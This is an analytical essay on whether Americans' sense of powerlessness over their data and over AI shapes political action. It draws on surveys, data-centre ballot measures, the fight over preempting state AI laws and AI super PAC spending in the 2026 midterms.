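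The vote is weak evidence about resigned people in particular. If three quarters of California's voters were resigned, like American internet users in the 2022 survey by Turow and colleagues, then anywhere from about 41 to 76 percent of the resigned voters voted yes. The proposition could not have passed without many of them, which counts against the idea that resignation makes people useless as supporters. But marking one more box on a ballot is one of the least demanding political acts. Getting the proposition onto the ballot was harder and took a rich man's money and persistence.

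### Trying to make people care more

Telling people that advanced AI is close does not seem to make them demand more from government. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated several policies, including retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

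Support for the policies barely moved. Worry about losing one's job rose modestly when Menon and Zhang combined the results for the three dates, but only the 2060 date raised it significantly by itself. They suggest that people found the distant forecast more believable.

Resignation could explain this reaction, since people who think nothing will help have no reason to ask for more when the danger comes closer. But disbelief in the forecast could also explain it, and the stronger reaction to 2060 points to disbelief. The policies Menon and Zhang asked about also mostly help workers cope with automation. Limits on automation are the closest to AI oversight, but they differ from safety tests or licences for developers. The survey is also more than two and a half years old, and a forecast that sounded far-fetched in March 2024 might not now.

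In the experiment by Jungherr and colleagues three months later, by contrast, reading about campaigns that used AI to deceive voters did raise support for halting powerful AI. This difference fits the idea that blame raises demand for regulation, since readers can blame the campaigns for the deception but a forecast about automation gives them no one to blame. However, the two experiments also asked about different policies.

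Campaigners have tried to find out which risks would move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each message came up about three times per person. Making respondents choose prevents them from rating everything highly.

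Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Messages about existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, came last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms to build demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic harms.

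The ranking is relative, so it can't show that the winning message would get anyone to act. A respondent had to pick a favourite even if none of the 18 messages would have persuaded her to sign a petition. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, and a real petition at the end of the survey would have been a better test of whether the foundation can do that. The test also took place before most of the 2026 reports of AI agents misbehaving, and those reports may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

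In focus groups from the same research, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Notice and consent similarly encourages people to treat protecting their data as their own responsibility. This hints at powerlessness, but people who think this way needn't feel powerless. Someone who believes she can save her career by learning new skills feels more in control than a resigned person does, and she has less reason to want a regulator.

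In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries by Trippenbach and colleagues, the people most worried about AI were not the ones the researchers thought most ready to act. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. But one of the two groups the researchers singled out as the best prospects for a campaign was made up of highly educated, avid AI users who protested far more often than other people in their countries. In a 2022 survey by Turow and colleagues, better-educated Americans were more likely to be resigned about their data. If educated people are both more resigned and more active, a simple comparison could make resignation look like a cause of activism when education explains both.

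### Data centres

A town's vote on a data centre changes nearly every part of Riker and Ordeshook's formula. The building would stand near the voters' homes, so the harm is concentrated. A few hundred votes can decide the result, so p, the chance that one vote is decisive, is much larger than in a Senate race. The vote also has a set date, a yes-or-no question and an official who has to carry out the result.

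Public opinion on data centres is less one-sided than opinion on AI regulation. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent were neutral. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that opinion has since become more hostile, though many people are still unsure. In the autumn, 61 percent of registered voters told Pew they disliked elected officials who support building data centres locally, and 8 percent liked them (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*).

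Yet this smaller majority has produced far more action than the larger one behind AI regulation. The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 142 activist groups in 24 states in its first report. Fortune reports that the count reached 396 by the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. By then the groups were active in 49 states, and legislators in 14 states had proposed statewide moratoriums, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Maine's legislature came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

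On 3 November 2026 voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts the results:

| Outcome | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved a limit or an objection | 27 | Five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums |
| Voters rejected a measure that favoured data centres | 13 | Four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio |
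| Voters rejected a limit | 1 | A review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota |

Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, and opponents won 31 of the 32 that had legal force. They had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year. But these votes took place where data centres were already controversial, and more than half were in Ohio, so they are not representative of American towns.

Opponents of data centres do less well outside the ballot box, and how well they do depends on what counts as winning. According to Data Center Watch, they blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That is about one in twenty of the 1,500 or more projects in development that February (Hatfield, 2026, *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*). The odds are much better where people organise. *$98 Billion in Data Centers Blocked in Single Quarter* reports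 that 66 percent of the 30 projects that faced organised protest in the second quarter of 2025 were blocked or delayed.

A company may still build a delayed project, though, so a delay isn't a victory. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, put blocked projects at $18 billion and delayed ones at $46 billion. If that proportion held among the 30 projects, protesters stopped fewer than one in five outright. Groups may also form mainly where a project already looks vulnerable, in which case some projects would have been blocked or delayed anyway.

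### Are the data-centre votes about AI?

Most of the evidence suggests that residents oppose data centres for the same reasons they might oppose any large, noisy building that uses a lot of water. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) emphasises energy costs and local control. Data Center Watch's first report gives a similar list and adds property values and green space. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune, complained that the cost of new infrastructure falls on "the people, the consumers of the utility".

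The wording of some measures supports this. Grove City in Ohio now requires a public vote on any development, whatever its purpose, that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs more than half a million gallons of water daily. Several other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. These rules restrict the resources a building uses, not what its computers do. A ban on data centres is therefore not AI oversight, and a company that can't build in one town can train the same model in another.

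Dislike of AI may still contribute to the opposition. Someone who already thinks AI will take her job has little reason to put up with a data centre's noise, and opposing it lets her resist the industry in a way national politics doesn't. Researchers could estimate how much this matters by describing the same building to some respondents as a centre for AI and to others as storage for bank records and family photographs. If both groups oppose it about equally, dislike of AI probably has little effect on the votes.

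Either way, local opposition is evidence against the broadest version of learned helplessness, in which failing to protect one's data makes a person passive in every area of life. Hundreds of groups formed in a country where about three quarters of people feel they have little control over their data. But if each of the 833 groups had a hundred active members, those members would be only about 0.03 percent of American adults, and all of them could come from the quarter who don't feel powerless. The ballot results are better evidence because they required majorities, though nobody asked those voters how they felt about their data.

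### The missing link between attitudes and acts

Polls measure how powerless people feel, while election results and counts of protest groups measure what people do, but the figures come from different people. Menon and Zhang did not ask respondents to take any action. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages were compelling but gave them no chance to act on them. Detter's analysis of privacy attitudes went no further than whether people wanted more regulation.

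Pew may already have much of the information needed to link feelings of powerlessness over personal data to voting. It checks whether members of its survey panel actually voted, and Kiley and colleagues use those records to identify people who voted in the 2024 election. Many of the same panel members have probably answered Pew's questions about control over personal data. Comparing the turnout of people who felt they had no control with that of others of the same age, education, income and party would show whether feeling powerless is associated with lower turnout. It would not show whether that feeling makes people less likely to vote based on data or AI issues, because turnout records don't include reasons.

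To test whether resignation reduces political action, a survey would have to measure resignation, political efficacy and worry, then offer respondents a real action, such as signing a petition for an AI safety law, sending a prepared letter to their representative or donating part of their survey payment. If resigned people support the law as much as others do but sign less often, resignation weakens action without changing opinion. Including an upcoming local vote, such as the data-centre measure that Mandan, North Dakota, has scheduled for December, would show whether resigned people hold back from politics in general or only when they see no way to win.

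## Which political coalitions does this make more likely?

People who feel powerless over their data or over AI are probably easier to recruit into coalitions that promise to stop something, such as a surveillance programme or a data centre, than into coalitions that promise them more choices. This is an inference from what resigned people believe, since no pollster seems to have asked members of these coalitions how resigned they are. American privacy politics has produced both kinds of coalition, which are a useful guide to the alliances that formed over AI in 2025 and 2026.

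### Past alliances over privacy

Civil libertarians of the left and right have twice come close to limiting government surveillance in the House of Representatives. In July 2013, seven weeks after newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents, the libertarian Republican Justin Amash and the liberal Democrat John Conyers proposed cutting off funding for the National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The House rejected their amendment by 217 votes to 205. In April 2024 a similar alliance proposed requiring officials to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages in a database of foreigners' communications that intelligence agencies collect without warrants. That amendment failed on a tie, 212 to 212.

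| Members voting for the limit | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 111 of 194 (57%) | 84 of 210 (40%) |
| Republicans | 94 of 228 (41%) | 128 of 214 (60%) |

Distrust of the intelligence agencies held these alliances together. Liberals worried about what the agencies might do to protesters and minorities, and conservatives worried about federal power. Neither side had to accept the other's wider politics to vote for a limit. Both times, the alliances lost votes because of warnings about terrorism and opposition from the White House and party leaders.

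The alliance stayed at about half the House, but its membership changed. A Democrat was president both times, so loyalty to the president can't explain why Democrats became less supportive and Republicans more so. The shift probably happened partly because many Republicans had come to distrust the FBI, which had wiretapped a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign under the same foreign-intelligence law. The alliance had one success, in 2015, when Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies.

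Alliances over what companies do with data have looked different, because some of the companies joined them. In 2021 Virginia passed a privacy law with support from Amazon and Microsoft and large majorities of both parties. It lets people opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The law suited companies because it was predictable and few customers would ever use it, and it let legislators vote for privacy. Several other states then passed similar laws.

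That alliance broke down in Congress, where members had to settle questions that each state could answer for itself. The 2022 privacy bill stalled over state laws and the right to sue. In 2024, the sponsors of a second bill removed its civil-rights protections to win Republican votes. Civil-rights groups turned against it, and the committee cancelled its vote because House Republican leaders still objected.

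A limit on the NSA would have protected people who are resigned to losing their privacy without requiring them to do anything, but Virginia's law protects them from advertisers only if they opt out one company at a time, which they already think is pointless.

### Felt control and trust in government

The kind of AI oversight people will accept should depend on how much control they feel they have over AI in their own lives and whether they trust the government to supervise it. Combining these two factors gives four groups. The grid below is an inference from the mechanisms that could link powerlessness to demand for regulation, and no published survey has tested it. Organisations are matched to groups by what they ask for, which doesn't show how their members feel.

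| | Low trust in government | High trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| **Low felt control** | Bans and local vetoes. Resembles opponents of data centres and the populist right around Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist | An agency that can test and license AI. Resembles labour unions, consumer advocates and many AI-safety organisations |
| **High felt control** | Self-management, through settings, skills and switching products. Resembles technology libertarians | Liability and courts, for cases that go wrong. Resembles business-friendly moderates in both parties |

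People who feel powerless and trust the government have reason to want inspectors. Those who feel powerless but distrust it would probably prefer rules that leave officials little to decide, such as a ban or a public vote. People who feel in control have less need of either. Among them, those who trust public institutions may still want courts to compensate them when a product harms them, while those who don't will mostly want to be left alone.

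Pew's surveys give a rough estimate of each group's size. In 2025, 57 percent of Americans felt they had little or no control over AI in their lives, and in early 2026, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. If the two answers were unrelated, about 38 percent of adults would feel little control and have little confidence in the government. Another 19 percent would feel little control but have more confidence, 29 percent would feel more control but have little confidence, and 14 percent would be higher on both. The share low on both could be anywhere from 24 to 57 percent. If it is near the middle of that range, the largest group wants limits on AI and doubts whoever would enforce them.

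The grid has three weaknesses. Trust in government depends on who is president, so people would change groups after an election without changing their minds about AI. Support for liability doesn't belong to one group, because people who distrust regulators may like the idea of a jury. "Government" can also mean Congress, a state legislature or a town council, which people trust to different degrees.

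### The fight over state AI laws

The best test of the grid so far is the fight over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. States have written most US AI rules, and the industry and the Trump administration have tried several times to replace or suspend them.

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
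| November to December 2025 | A provision in the annual defence bill | It failed in the face of opposition from both parties |
| December 2025 | An executive order against state AI laws | Trump issued it, but an order cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | A White House framework for Congress to enact | Congress had passed no AI safeguards by mid-September |
| June 2026 | The draft Great American AI Act, with a three-year freeze on some state laws | House Democrats rejected it within hours |

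The populist right's objections to preemption closely match the attitudes of the low-control, low-trust group. When the White House was considering the executive order, Joe Allen, a Bannon ally, objected to "handing the reins of AI to tech corps and an ineffective Congress", as Axios reported in *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). The draft order Axios had seen would set up a task force to sue states and would attach conditions to federal grants.

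On the left, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology companies, took the same side for a different reason. In *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, it urged legislators to defend the states' authority to protect their residents. Its argument relies on trust in state government, while Allen's is closer to distrust of everyone in Washington. They could oppose preemption together without agreeing on what the states should do next.

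The industry's allies tried to split this coalition over child safety. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had led the removal of the ten-year ban after concluding that a proposed compromise would not protect children. That autumn, Republican leaders considered combining preemption with rules to protect children online, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). The plan still failed. Whitford (2025), in *Second withering of US state AI law preemption push shows losing strategy*, concluded that supporters of preemption might have to write a real federal framework to overcome coordinated opposition from both parties.

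The next proposals partly did that. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), from the legislative tracking firm MultiState, describes a bill from Blackburn that covers children, consumer safety and platforms' liability. The White House framework of March 2026 offered opponents much less. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits and avoid a new rulemaking agency, and that the technology industry praised it. Meanwhile, the administration was pressing its allies in Florida and Utah to hold back on state AI laws, which suggests that some Republicans outside Washington did not want the national party's policy.

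The June draft, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, offered the most. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year in exchange for freezing state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one AI-safety organisation thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

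This fits the grid poorly, because according to the grid unions and safety organisations should want a federal overseer, and the draft offered a form of one. They may have thought the audits too weak, or they may have expected a federal regulator under this president to do little and preferred to keep the state laws. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that overriding state laws will require a bipartisan compromise. Having a sponsor from each party was not enough for the June draft.

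Industry's position is harder to place. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the industry-funded network Leading the Future, backs preemption without new federal protections against AI harms. Its director, Nathan Leamer, argued that existing fraud and product-liability law is enough, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. His argument sounds like that of the group that relies on courts, but American product liability is mostly state law, and the White House framework would override state laws on developers' liability. If Leamer's position and the framework both prevailed, people could lose some of the lawsuits he was relying on to deal with harms.

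Congressional procedure explains much of why the opponents of preemption succeeded and the surveillance reformers narrowly failed. Amash and Conyers needed a majority to change an existing programme, whereas the defenders of state AI laws only had to stop a bill. A coalition that wants a federal AI agency would, like Amash and Conyers, need a majority.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

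AI industry money backed two sides in these elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Its largest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Including smaller groups, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

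The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most capable models. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Because both leading candidates supported AI oversight, we can infer little from the result about whether Democratic voters wanted it.

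In November, Democrats won control of Congress, and candidates with AI money behind them did about as well as their party. The figures below come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from committees against strict rules or for data centres | Annie Andrews (D) won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
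| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from Leading the Future | Flint conceded to Sam Forstag (D) |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Shomari Figures (D) won |
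| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7%, over an independent |

In these six races, Public First's preferred side won two and lost two, and the side preferred by Leading the Future or its allies won one and lost two. Every Democrat won, so party explains these results better than AI policy does. Public First, which favoured stronger safeguards, often backed Republicans, who had a bad year. Many other AI-funded candidates won, but mostly in safe seats where the money could hardly have affected the result.

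Industry money may have somewhat hurt the candidates who received it. Andrews mocked her opponent as "Data Center Darline" over her donors. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes super PACs changing tactics amid a backlash from both parties. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and still held $34 million in cash. That month, according to Stan, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

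The issue appears more important in voters' own accounts than in the spending results. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote. Most people who opposed having one in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Data centres may have moved some votes, but opposition to them rarely outweighed party loyalty.

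Some Democrats campaigned on data centres. In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales-tax exemption for them, and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after urging her opponent, Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In Ohio, Trapnell notes, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and won. All three ran in a strongly Democratic year, so we can't tell from their victories how much the issue helped.

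### Will AI divide the parties?

One forecast is a lasting cross-party majority for AI oversight. Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI, and most voters in both want more regulation. The gap between the parties' voters did not visibly widen during a campaign year full of arguments about data centres. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring 2026 poll, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in its summer poll they were 22 points more likely. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an 18-point gap in an October survey of 2,980 adults. That survey came from a different pollster, so the apparent narrowing may not be real.

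Distrust of the companies is even more widespread. In the October survey, 71 percent said they did not trust big technology companies at all to develop data centres in society's interest, and 59 percent said the same of the national government. A politician of either party could hope to win support by blaming the companies.

The rival forecast is that AI will become another issue on which Democrats and Republicans disagree out of party loyalty. In the spring, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap is enormous, though the Annenberg centre points out that it was the smallest among the eight subjects it tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. People largely agree when pollsters ask about AI policy, but they disagree almost completely when asked about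 the politicians.

Members of Congress have already diverged by party on data centres. Newsweek scored their records from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and on that subject Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). The parties were more mixed on other AI questions. Groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats.

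Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how they thought AI would affect jobs, prices and product quality (described in Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). They sorted people into four groups by their pattern of answers. People who saw AI as a threat to workers preferred policies to slow or stop job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans. Optimists preferred help with adapting, such as retraining. These beliefs lined up with existing party preferences, and the researchers warned that politicians could easily exploit the division.

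That is evidence that a partisan fight could develop, but it doesn't show that one will. The survey was conducted at one point in time and covered the economics of AI, not whether anyone should inspect frontier models. Partisans who disagree about retraining can still agree about safety tests.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when politicians take sides on AI. Their preregistered experiment surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read nothing, and the others read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The first said AI and automation would create jobs and promised to promote the technologies, the second said they would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers, and the third said the future was uncertain and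 promised both. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions that matched the statements.

| Statement | Effect on wanting politicians to intervene | Effect on willingness to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant effect |

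The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised worry about jobs mainly among optimists, so opinion became less divided. The effects did not differ significantly by ideology or country. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little incentive to campaign on AI, because doing so does not mobilise one side against the other.

Only two of the three statements reduced the potential for mobilisation, although their paper's subtitle says that politicising AI does so. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a campaigner for AI oversight would say, raised demand for intervention and did not significantly reduce support for petitions. About 43 percent said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent of the sample signed one through a link at the end. More than half of those who signed chose the balanced petition.

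A more serious limit on the experiment as a forecast is that Battiston and colleagues invented the politician, so that participants would not think they were reading a real leader's speech. Issues usually become partisan when voters learn which side their own leaders are on, and these participants had no real leader to follow. So the results suggest that arguments about AI don't divide people by themselves, but they don't show what would happen if Trump or a Democratic nominee made the argument. The effects on policy views had also disappeared when the researchers resurveyed 2,991 participants about two months later.

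The evidence fits both forecasts if one is about voters and the other about politicians. Voters in both parties will probably keep wanting more AI oversight, because support for it is broad and two years of news have not split it. The politicians who act on that support are more likely to divide, since the parties already differ on data centres and the current president's party has tied itself to the industry. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that lawmakers had recently become more willing to regulate AI development but that there was no quick path to a law. In September, some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

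From January 2027, a federal AI law will need the votes of a Democratic Congress and either Trump's signature or two thirds of both houses. Passing one in the next two years will therefore require a cross-party deal, though that doesn't make a deal likely.

### Choice or limits

Resignation could affect which of these coalitions grows by making some promises more believable than others. A law modelled on Virginia's might give people the right to know when a company uses AI to judge them and to opt out. A law that sets safety tests for developers would not require the public to do anything. Someone who thinks her refusals never work has reason to doubt the opt-out, but she has no similar reason to doubt the tests unless she also thinks regulators will fail.

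The closest evidence is that young Europeans who thought data collection had harmed them personally wanted less individual control over it, although resignation may not have been the reason. The contrast between unused privacy rights and local votes against data centres also suggests less interest in individual control, but both comparisons are loose. California's Proposition 24 offered individual rights and won a majority, but it also created an agency, so voters did not have to choose between the two kinds of protection.

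A good objection to this argument is that resigned people, by definition, want control, and most Americans want more control over AI in their lives. A politician who promises it may appeal to them more than an agency they have never heard of. But the promise might win their approval in a poll without getting them to attend a meeting, since they have already been promised control over cookies.

Resignation also may not stop companies from getting choice-based laws for AI. The state privacy laws passed without much public pressure in either direction, and companies and legislators don't need resigned voters' support if the public isn't paying attention. AI gets far more attention than data brokers did in 2021, which makes it harder to pass a law quietly. But a coalition for collective limits would have to keep that attention for years, and the people most likely to join it expect to lose.

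Low trust in government is a further obstacle for those who want to supervise frontier models. On the grid, people who feel powerless and distrust officials should be drawn to bans and local vetoes, which they can understand and enforce by voting. But a local veto over a building doesn't let a town test a model that a company trains somewhere else. AI-safety organisations that want a national agency would need many of these people on their side. They could probably win over more of them with rules that leave officials little discretion, published test results and a right to sue than by asking them to trust the regulator.
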